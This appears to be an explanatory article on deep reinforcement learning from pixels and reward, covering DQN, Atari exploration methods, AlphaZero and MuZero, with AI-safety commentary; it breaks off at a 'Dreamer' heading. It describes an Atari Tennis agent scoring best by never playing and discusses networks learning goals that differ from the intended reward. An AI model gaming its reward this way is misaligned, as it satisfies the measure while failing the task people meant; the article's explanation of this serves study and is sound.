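# Learning from raw sensory input without hand-coded domain knowledge, and what it means for AI safety

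## What learning from raw input and reward means

Learning from raw input is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task by trial and error from unprocessed observations, such as the pixels on a screen, and a numerical reward. Its programmers do not tell it what a ball, a wall or an enemy is. The approach is part of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which behaviour that brings more reward becomes more likely. Most of its successes come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with several layers chooses or evaluates the actions. Games have been the main testing ground because they come with a score and a computer can replay them millions of times. The subject matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because the people who build such a system do not write its concepts or aims,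 so they cannot simply look them up.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

RL divides the world into an agent, which is the learning program, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how the two interact in games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. At each time step, the agent picks one of the joystick actions that the game allows. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, carries out the action and returns the new screen image and a reward, which is the change in the score. The agent receives only the image, the reward, a signal that the game has ended and the set of possible actions. It has no access to the emulator's internal record of where things are.

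A reward can arrive thousands of time steps after the action that earned it, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. RL methods therefore judge an action by the return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a player in a shooting game has two options. Firing now hits a small target for 5 points, with no rewards afterwards, and the return is 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 5. Taking two steps to get into position and then hitting a big target for 10 points gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so waiting is better. If γ is 0.5, the return from waiting is only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and firing now is better. The designers choose γ, so they partly control how far-sighted the behaviour becomes.

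An agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Sutton and Barto (2018) note in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a situation or from an action taken in it. In the example, the action "move into position" has a value of 8.1 although its immediate reward is zero. An agent with accurate action values can take the action with the highest value without any further planning.

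The agent can learn those values because the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. One step into the patient option, the remaining return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and 0.9 × 9 gives 8.1 again. This lets the agent correct its estimates before the game ends. In temporal-difference learning, it compares its current estimate with the reward it gets plus the discounted estimate one step later, and shifts the earlier estimate towards that sum. Over many games, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the late rewards they led to. The agent also has to explore, for instance by choosing a random action some of the time, or it would never discover the big target.

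### From pixels to action scores

In a small game, the agent could keep its value estimates in a table with one row per situation. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so the agent uses a neural network instead. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and it can give similar value estimates to similar screens, including screens it has never received before.

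The network Mnih and colleagues used takes in the last four screens, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single screen would not show which way a ball is moving. The first layer has 16 filters. Each is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives a high output wherever the patch under it fits its pattern. The second layer applies 32 filters to the outputs of the first, so it can respond to combinations of patterns. Each of the 256 units in the third layer takes input from the whole second layer. The last layer estimates the return from each available action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Except when it makes a random move to explore, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

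Those layer sizes give roughly 680,000 weights. They start out random, and no programmer assigns a filter or a unit to the ball. The network learns only from the error in its estimate for the chosen action, which may be too high or too low. For every weight, the training procedure calculates which small change would reduce that error. If the ball's position helps predict the return, weights that pick out the ball reduce the error, so training favours them. A representation is a resulting pattern of activity that stands for something in the input or the situation. A researcher has to examine a given network to find out whether it has one for "ball".

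"Raw" is a matter of degree here. People chose to drop the colour, stack four frames, and use sliding filters, which suit pictures. The filters are an inductive bias, which means something that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. Sutton and Barto still accept the word "raw" because the same preprocessing was used for all the games and contained almost nothing about any one of them. That seems fair if "raw" means only that the system was free of game-specific knowledge.

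### Programs with hand-written knowledge

Chess programs long worked very differently, combining a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a number (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). The design goes back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A very simple evaluation function might count nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, and subtract something for an exposed king. If such a program gives up a rook to win a queen, a reader can find the reason in the code, in terms a chess player would use.

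Writing down domain knowledge is hard. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the usual method as years of work with human experts to imitate their judgement. Tesauro adds that the experts were sometimes wrong, and that those in backgammon and Othello had given up many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, first demonstrated in 1956, is an intermediate case. It adjusted the weights of its evaluation function through play, but Samuel supplied the features and fixed the weight of the most important one, the advantage in pieces. Its goal, which anyone could see by reading the program, was to get ahead in pieces. In checkers this is closely correlated with winning, but the program received no reward for winning itself. Sutton and Barto point out that nothing tied its estimates to the actual result of a game, and Samuel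 did find that long periods of self-play could make it worse.

### Four kinds of built-in knowledge

Learning "without domain knowledge" can mean several things, because designers can supply or withhold at least four kinds of help.

- *Features* are quantities that designers compute from the observation because they expect them to matter. Risi and Preuss (2020), in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, mention early Pac-Man networks whose inputs included the distance to the nearest ghost.
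- *The rules of the environment* help an agent when it can consult them to look ahead before it acts. Every simulator runs on rules, but an agent that only receives the next screen has no access to them.
- *Human examples* are records of people doing the task. The Go program AlphaGo started from the games of strong human players, and its successor AlphaGo Zero did without them.
- *A network pre-trained on human data* already has weights that text or images made by people have shaped, before any reward arrives.

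| System | Features | Rules | Human examples | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent trained from pixels | no | no | no | no |
| AlphaZero (Go, chess and shogi) | no, but a board instead of pixels | yes | no | no |
| MuZero (plans with a model it has learned) | no | not for looking ahead | no | no |
| Language model trained further by reinforcement | no | depends on the task | usually | yes |

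Unlike the other systems, the language model may well have gotten its concepts from text that people wrote, so its successes are weak evidence about what raw input and reward can produce alone.

### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM and presented in 1992. It used a network with 40 hidden units (units between input and output) to estimate from a position how the game would end. After each roll of the dice, the program scored the position that each of the roughly 20 legal moves would lead to and played the best move. It played both sides this way. After each move, temporal-difference learning moved the previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it moved the last estimate closer to the result.

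The program started with random weights, so it played its first games badly, and they could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. After 200,000 games by Tesauro's count (Sutton and Barto give 300,000), it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. When Tesauro examined the weights, he found patterns that roughly matched features an engineer might have designed.

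Tesauro called these experiments "completely knowledge-free". The program had no built-in knowledge of strategy, but it did have the rules, which it needed to list the legal moves. Its 198 inputs also reflected some knowledge of the game. Sutton and Barto explain that the inputs included one unit for a lone checker, which the opponent can hit, and another for two or more checkers on a point, where the opponent cannot land.

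A nearly raw board was enough for strong intermediate play, but the program came close to the world's best players only after Tesauro added expert features. Version 1.0, which used Neurogammon's hand-made features, lost 13 points in total over 51 games against top players. Version 2.1, which also searched ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

Attempts to repeat the backgammon success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih and colleagues report a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force the program into varied positions and make the value function smooth.

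### The Arcade Learning Environment

Testing a method on one game cannot show whether it is general, and researchers who invent their own test problems can unintentionally choose ones that suit their method. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted tests that were varied, interesting enough to represent problems an agent might face in practice, and created by an independent party. The Atari 2600 had more than 500 games, which their makers had designed to entertain people.

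The Arcade Learning Environment is software that gives every game it supports the same interface. Each observation is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours. The 18 actions are nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in score. Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers tune their method on a few games and then test it, ideally only once, on games they had not used. They tuned on five games and tested on 50 others, which they drew at random from 123 suitable titles.

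An agent in this set-up still learns each test game from scratch, in their case over 5,000 plays. The procedure therefore tests whether a learning method carries over to new games, not whether a trained agent does.

The benchmark's first agents relied on hand-made features. One set recorded which colours appeared in each of 224 tiles of the screen. Another, DISCO, tried to detect objects and sort them into classes. It did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning but much worse on the rest, which shows why testing on unseen games mattered. Learning agents beat simple baselines such as random play in 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that never plays never loses a point. The reward accurately matched the game's score, but the behaviour that did best on it was not what people mean by playing tennis.

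### What the source code leaves open

Any agent trained in this way raises two safety questions. The first is which objects and regularities of its world the network represents. The second is which goal it has learned, meaning what its behaviour steers towards, including in situations that did not occur in training.

For Samuel's program or a hand-written chess engine, the source code mostly answers both questions. The source code of a pixel-trained agent contains the layer sizes, the learning rule, γ and the reward, but later Atari work shows that these leave both questions largely unanswered. Sutton and Barto describe a program that trained separately on 49 games, starting each time from new random weights with the same architecture and settings, and learned 49 different policies. The differences between the Pong player and the Breakout player were all in the weights, which are not labelled.

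The code specifies the reward, but that does not mean it specifies the trained network's goal. The reward determines only what training reinforces. The finished network turns pixels into action scores, and it continues to do so when no reward is computed. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise the total reward. This is unobjectionable as a definition of the learning problem, but it encourages readers to mistake the reward for the network's goal.

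Suppose that in some training game every enemy ship is red and nothing else is. One network learns to give high scores to shots at ships, and another to shots at red things. Both earn the same return under the same reward code, and they behave differently only when a blue ship or a red rock appears. This problem is different from a badly chosen reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game, which a careful reader of the code could foresee. In the ship example the reward is correct, and reading the code would not reveal which of the two networks training had produced.

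## Training runs from pixels and score

The most influential system of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues, which the London company DeepMind presented in 2013 and expanded in 2015. It combines a neural network with an older RL method called Q-learning. The same learning procedure did well on dozens of games. It scored almost nothing on a few others, mainly because it never came across a reward to learn from, and a good deal of later Atari research has focused on those games.

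### How a deep Q-network learns

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then choosing the best action at every later step. For DQN, a situation is the stack of four grey screens. The network has one output per action, so a single pass scores every action. The 2015 version also merged each frame with the one before it, because the console draws some objects only on even frames and others only on odd ones.

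Q-learning is a kind of temporal-difference learning in which the target for each estimate uses the value of the best next action:

target = r + γ max Q(s', a')

Here s' is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in it. If the game has ended, the target is just r. Training changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the target and the current estimate.

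In this example, the agent breaks a brick in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and gets a reward of 1. The discount rate is 0.99, as in DeepMind's 2015 work, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the current estimate is 5.0, the error is 0.95 and the squared error is about 0.90. One update raises the estimate a little toward 5.95. It also shifts the estimates for similar screens, because the network uses the same weights for every screen.

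The target uses the value of the best next action, even when the agent took a different one. This lets the agent explore and still learn about good play. DeepMind lowered the probability of a random move from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, then kept it there.

Score scales vary widely between games, so during training DeepMind replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This clipping let it use the same learning rate for all the games, but it can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a player can hit a 5-point target now or a 10-point target two steps later, and γ is 0.9. Without clipping, waiting is better because the later hit is worth 8.1. With clipping, both hits count as 1, so firing now is better because the later hit is worth only 0.81. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

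### Replay memory and the target network

Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, which means its estimates keep growing instead of settling. Most of the field had therefore gone back to simpler linear functions. DQN uses two techniques to counter divergence, each addressing a different source of instability.

DQN uses a replay memory because learning from experience in the order it arrives causes two problems. Successive screens are nearly identical, so consecutive updates would teach the network almost the same thing. The current policy also determines what data comes next. If the highest-scoring action is "left", the agent spends its time on the left of the screen and learns mostly about that side, which can trap it in a poor policy. The replay memory stores each step as a record of situation, action, reward and next situation, and keeps the most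 recent million frames. DQN draws 32 records at random for each update, so each batch mixes many moments and many past versions of the policy, and each record can contribute to several updates.

The 2015 version computes targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which stays frozen for a fixed number of updates between refreshes. Without it, the same weights produce both the current estimate and the next-step value inside the target, so raising one often raises the other. In the Breakout example, suppose an update lifts the current estimate from 5.0 to 5.5 and, because the two screens look alike, also lifts the next value from 5 to 5.5. The target is now 1 + 0.99 × 5.5 = 6.445, and the error is 0.945, down only slightly from 0.95. Over many updates, this can make the estimates oscillate or diverge. With the frozen copy, the target stays at 5.95 and the error falls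 to 0.45.

The 2013 algorithm had the replay memory but no separate target network. Mnih and colleagues had no proof that it would converge, though none of their runs diverged. *From Pixels to Actions*, by DeepMind's Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), reported that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

A third problem is that taking the max of imperfect estimates tends to make the target too high. If four actions are each worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4.6, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.4, the max is 5.4. A later variant, double Q-learning, reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of weights and evaluating it with another.

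### Seven games in 2013

The first test covered seven games, with 10 million frames of training on each. The architecture, learning algorithm and settings were the same for every game, except that the agent chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth. The lasers in that game blink at a rate that made them invisible when the agent used every fourth frame.

The human figures are an expert player's median scores after about two hours of practice on each game. The last column of the table shows DQN's score on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. DeepMind adopted this scale in 2015, but the percentages here are calculated from the 2013 scores.

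| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning agent | DQN | Expert human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

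DQN beat the earlier learning agents on all seven games, although those agents had more help. They received each of the console's 128 colours as a separate channel. Many games draw each type of object in its own colour, so the channels often came close to a map of the objects.

An evolutionary method beat DQN on one game, Space Invaders, with a best score of 1,720 to DQN's 1,075. It found a fixed sequence of moves that worked and repeated it. DQN made a random move 5% of the time during testing, so it had to handle unexpected positions. Mnih and colleagues attributed DQN's weak results on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the longer-range strategies those games require.

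### Forty-nine games in 2015

In February 2015, DeepMind published a much larger test in the journal *Nature*. The network had grown to three filter layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and a combining layer of 512 units. It trained for 50 million frames per game. Each of these stood for four frames on the console, which runs at 60 frames per second, so the training came to around 38 days of play.

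This time the comparison was with a professional games tester, who also practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. Each network played 30 rounds, also of up to five minutes.

According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. The paper set its threshold for human-level play at 75% of the human tester's score, so a network could meet it while scoring noticeably lower than the tester. DQN passed that threshold on more than half of the games.

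DQN's large percentages also depend as much on the human chosen for comparison as on the network. In Pong, the 2013 expert typically lost by three points, whereas *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a professional's average as a win by 14.6. Measured against that professional, DQN's 2013 result drops from 232% to about 115%, which is still above the human's score.

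The network learned some far-sighted strategies. In Breakout, it dug a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. The game gave no extra points for tunneling, but over many updates, the points from those bricks raised the estimated value of the earlier shots that opened the tunnel.

### One method and 49 separate players

The 2015 result is informative because the settings were fixed. If engineers had adjusted the system for each game, a high score might have reflected their knowledge of that game. The team chose the settings through an informal search on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, then kept them unchanged. The other 44 games therefore tested whether the procedure carried over, although the system still had some built-in knowledge.

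The 49 networks shared a training procedure, but each started from new random weights, so 38 days of training on Breakout did not help the network that learned Pong. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent", which fits the procedure but could mislead a reader about the trained networks, because DeepMind tested each one on the same unaltered game it had trained on.

Later variants raised the scores without changing this arrangement. One of them, prioritised replay, draws records with large errors from the memory more often than others. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) reports that it improved results on 41 of the 49 games and reached human level on 35. These methods still made no progress on a handful of games.

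### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated DQN

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth of rooms to find keys and jewels. Hosu and Rebedea found that existing deep RL agents played it, and the detective game Private Eye, no better than a random player. Humans score far higher. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) reports an average human score of 4,182 points in Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, a professional scores about 69,571 points, compared with 25 for random play.

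The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down two ladders, cross the screen using a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder. DQN chooses among 18 actions several times a second. If only one action were right each time and the route took just 20 decisions, random choices would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. The real odds are better because many sequences reach the key and some joystick positions have the same effect, but they are still far too low for an agent that explores by occasional random moves.

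In Montezuma's Revenge, every reward is 0 until the agent touches the key. Before that, each target in the update rule is 0 plus a discounted estimate that is not based on any reward either, so the updates can't teach the agent how to score. A larger replay memory does not help if every record in it has zero reward. The agent can also stand still without penalty, whereas an idle player in Pong soon loses points, which teaches the network to avoid idling.

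Hosu and Rebedea point out that a person who sees the explorer on a ladder tries up and down because they know what ladders are for, while DQN has to discover this. They also note that good play in both games requires memory. Private Eye has long stretches of road that look the same, and the player must carry stolen goods back to the right building. A stack of four frames covers a fraction of a second, so even with better exploration the network would have no record of where the player has been.

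The researchers saved 100 positions from a person's play in each game and started each training round from one of them, so that random moves could reach some reward. The agents then improved substantially over 50 million frames. But the tests also started from these positions, so the scores do not show that the agents could make progress from the beginning of the game.

### Bonuses for exploring

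Another approach is to reward the agent for finding something new by adding an exploration bonus to the game's reward. This bonus can be positive long before the agent gets the first key. In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) compute such a bonus from novelty and surprise. Novelty is high when a network that compresses and rebuilds images reconstructs the current screen poorly. Surprise is high when the next situation differs from what the agent's networks predicted. They tested this on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole, not on Atari.

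Random network distillation (RND) is a widely used exploration bonus for Atari. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens than on screens like those it was trained on, so its error can serve as the bonus. The bonus for entering a room shrinks as the room becomes familiar.

Bonuses based on prediction error have a weakness called the noisy-TV problem. A screen of random static never becomes predictable, so an agent can keep collecting the bonus by staying in front of it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvement in prediction instead, since an agent can't get better at predicting pure noise.

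On Montezuma's Revenge, this method made some progress within 20 million steps, whereas RND took 50 million. Never Give Up (NGU), an earlier bonus method, earned no reward in 50 million steps, but this is weak evidence against it because the code was a re-implementation and the run may have been too short. These results suggest that methods that can make progress on this game, unlike DQN, need tens of millions of steps to begin doing so.

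### Searching from saved positions

An agent that follows an exploration bonus must learn to return to the edge of the area it has explored, then learn again when the bonus moves elsewhere. The Go-Explore algorithm of 2019 avoids this by treating exploration as a search problem. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping nearly identical ones into "cells". It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. In a simulator, it can return by restoring a saved state, so it doesn't lose a promising position deep in a maze.

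The search yields successful sequences of moves but not a policy that can cope with variation, so a second phase uses those sequences to train one. Training starts near the end of a successful sequence, where the reward is only a few steps away. Once the agent can reliably reach the reward from there, the starting point moves further back, until the agent can play from the beginning.

Go-Explore succeeded on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, two games with very rare rewards. How much of this counts as learning from raw input depends on how the cells are defined. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes the version of Go-Explore with domain knowledge, in which a cell for Montezuma's Revenge consists of the level, the room, the keys held and the explorer's rough position, all read from the console's memory. This version's settings also give weight to holding more keys. Someone who knew the game chose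 those quantities, so a good score from this version is not evidence that pixels and reward were enough. Other versions build the cells from coarsened images, although people still design the coarsening.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) explores without cells. Its method, Go-With-Uncertainty, runs several copies of the game in parallel (32 in some experiments) and plays random moves in each for 3 to 20 steps. It then selects the surviving copy with the most reward so far, breaking ties in favor of the screen that is least familiar by the RND measure. Copies in which the player has died restart from the selected copy's position. If the player has died in every copy, the whole group returns to an earlier saved state. As in Go-Explore, the method then trains a policy by working backwards from the end of the best runs.

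Mhammedi and Cohan report that the search needed about a tenth of the interaction that standard bonus methods use. They claim the best results so far, by a wide margin, on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. The method also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from images, with rare rewards and no human demonstrations. The reduction in interaction depends on being able to restore any earlier state during training, though the finished policy does not need these resets. A simulator allows them, but a physical robot usually does not, so the step count is not directly comparable with that of an agent that must continue from wherever it ends up.

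### Agent57 and Wayfarer

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) kept exploration bonuses and combined them with most of the methods that had worked since DQN. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists Agent57's components as a DQN with memory of past observations, a network that estimates the spread of possible returns and not just their average, and NGU's exploration bonus. Agent57 learns a range of policies, some strongly favoring novelty and others mainly the score, and a "meta-controller" selects which to use during training. The selection matters because the bonus is essential in Montezuma's Revenge but a distraction in Pong. Agent57 scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It scored 790 on Breakout, compared with 168 for the first DQN.

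Agent57 is a distributed system that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Much of the current work studies how well an agent can learn from a single stream of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents one such agent, Wayfarer, which learns its own skills. A skill, or "option", consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. Crossing a room can then be one decision instead of dozens, so the agent needs fewer lucky choices to reach the first key.

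Designers usually supply such skills, but Wayfarer derives them from the order in which observations occur. One network learns a set of features that change as slowly as possible during play. In a labyrinth, screens from the same room follow one another closely while moves between distant rooms are rare, so a slow feature tends to separate regions with few connections between them. Each feature u gives two skills, one rewarded for increasing it and the other for decreasing it:

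reward for increasing u = u(later screen) − u(current screen)

If u is low on one side of the labyrinth and high on the other, the two skills are crossing the labyrinth and coming back, and neither requires any points from the game.

A countdown clock also changes slowly, but a skill based on it would be useless because the agent cannot affect the clock. Wayfarer therefore trains the same network to infer the agent's actions from earlier and later screens, which favours features of things the agent can affect.

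The main network is a variant of DQN with prioritised replay, a target network and double Q-learning, and it chooses among both joystick actions and skills. It compresses returns with a function close to the square root instead of clipping rewards. In the shooting example, this turns the returns of 5 and 8.1 into about 1.4 and 2.0, so waiting still has a higher value than firing. Wayfarer appears to use its skills mostly at the edge of familiar territory and to go back to single actions once it knows an area.

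Lintunen and Machado claim that Wayfarer, using one configuration for all the games, achieves the best results among single-stream agents on a set of ten especially hard Atari games. The largest gains were in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The claim does not cover distributed agents such as Agent57. Like DQN, Wayfarer learns each game separately.

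## Training runs with search and learned models

DQN acts on its value estimates without looking ahead. A system that plans must predict the results of its actions. DeepMind's Go and chess programs used the rules of the game to do this. Later systems instead learned a world model from experience, which is information inside an agent that lets it predict the consequences of its actions. Over successive projects, the designers withheld first the human games and then the rules, although the latest system in the series uses human play again.

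### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. According to Plaat, experts had expected such a win to be at least another ten years away. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and, unlike AlphaGo, used no human examples. It started from random weights and learned only from games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight. It also tuned the search settings for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the extra positions and the Go-specific tuning so that it could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where pawns only move forward and a reflected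 board is a different position. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the random exploration noise, which was scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

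Before each move, the program runs a tree search, with 800 simulations during training. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, using the rules to work out each new position, until it reaches one that the search has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move leading to it. If the game has ended, the program uses the true result under the rules instead.

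The search favours moves that have done well so far, that the network rates as likely, or that it has rarely tried. A simplified version of the selection rule, which DeepMind later published for a successor program, is:

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and P is the network's probability for it. Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network assigns 80% to A and 20% to B. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average of 0.5, and B has 20 visits and an average of 0.6. The scores are about 0.62 for A and 0.72 for B, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay the same, about 550 of the 800 simulations go to B and 250 to A, so B gets most of the visits even though the network gave A the higher probability.

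That difference is what the network learns from. During training, AlphaZero picks its moves in proportion to the visits, plays both sides to the end, and gets the result z from the rules. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

Here π is the share of visits that each move received, p is the network's probability for it, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The first term moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's 80/20 split towards the search's 31/69. The next search then starts from better guesses, so it can produce better targets. No person labels a move as good, but training relies heavily on the rules, which keep every simulated position legal and score every finished game correctly.

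### AlphaZero's results and its built-in knowledge

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. Google's specialised chips did the computation, with 5,000 generating the games and 64 more training the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine with hand-written evaluation features, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi engine Elmo 90 to 8, with two draws. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

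In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. The match is only a rough comparison of the two methods, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and a fixed minute per move prevented either program from saving time for difficult positions.

The paper describes the learning as *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, a description that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has disputed. Silver and colleagues do list what they built in:

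- The network's inputs and outputs have the grid structure of the board.
- The search has perfect knowledge of the rules.
- The encoding of positions and moves also reflects rules, such as those for castling and promotion.
- The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of exploration noise.
- The typical length of a game determines when to stop a long one and call it a draw.

AlphaZero differs most from a pixel-trained agent in how the game is encoded. In chess, the network receives 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. For each of the last eight positions, one grid marks the current player's pawns, another the opponent's knights, and so on. A few more grids record things like castling rights. AlphaZero therefore started with the pieces already sorted by type and owner. Some of the structure seems to have mattered little. When DeepMind replaced the grid of possible chess moves with a plain list,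 training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

During training, AlphaZero frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings, although it had no access to human games. Other researchers later found familiar chess concepts inside its network, and still others found exploitable flaws in superhuman Go programs. The openings and match scores are therefore not enough to determine what such a network has learned.

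### MuZero's three functions

AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator, which most real problems do not have. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept the search and replaced the simulator with a network. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

- The *representation* function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a large block of numbers: s₀ = h(observations).
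- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r, s₁ = g(s₀, a).
- The *prediction* function turns a hidden state into action probabilities and a value: p, v = f(s₁).

To consider a knight move followed by a pawn reply, MuZero applies h once to the real board and then g twice, first with the knight move and then with the pawn move. It applies f to each hidden state. It never computes where the pieces would stand after these moves.

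In training, the program takes a stored position from real play and the five actions that followed it. It applies h once and g five times, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. The predicted reward should match the real reward, the value should match the later return, and the action probabilities should match how often the search at that point visited each action. The program uses the errors to adjust all three functions together.

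No term in this loss compares a hidden state with the board or the screen. Earlier world models usually had to reconstruct their observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped this requirement so that the network would not use capacity on irrelevant detail. The hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help predict reward, value or policy, so two Atari screens that differ only in their scenery could have the same hidden state.

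Someone trying to read MuZero's plans can tell from the hidden state whether a planned action would damage an object only if that object's condition was useful for prediction. It may well have been, since good play depends on much of what is on the board, but training doesn't guarantee that the hidden state includes this information or determine how it is encoded. Theorists have proved that capable agents must have some kind of world model, but their proofs don't specify its internal form.

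DeepMind's claim that MuZero mastered the board games without the rules needs two small qualifications. First, the environment still supplied a list of legal moves for the current position in the actual game. MuZero had no such list deeper in the search tree, and it learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in play. It could search past the end of a game, where training had taught the network to keep predicting the same value. Second, MuZero still received the board in an encoding like AlphaZero's. Only the Atari version took in images, the last 32 colour frames together with the actions taken.

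### What the learned model contributed

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On the 57 Atari games, its median human-normalized score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, which repeatedly reran the search on its old games with the newest network to get fresh training targets, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or around 39 days of play.

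Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much planning helped. In Go, the trained program kept improving as its time per move increased to ten seconds, although it had trained with only about a tenth of a second. The learned model was therefore still useful in searches far larger than those in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. The program also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network's first choice.

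Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pacman, the team replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. The result comes from a single game, but it suggests that in Atari much of the benefit of planning ends up in the policy. If so, someone who inspected only the search in the finished program could miss where a decision came from.

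### Dreamer's imagined practice

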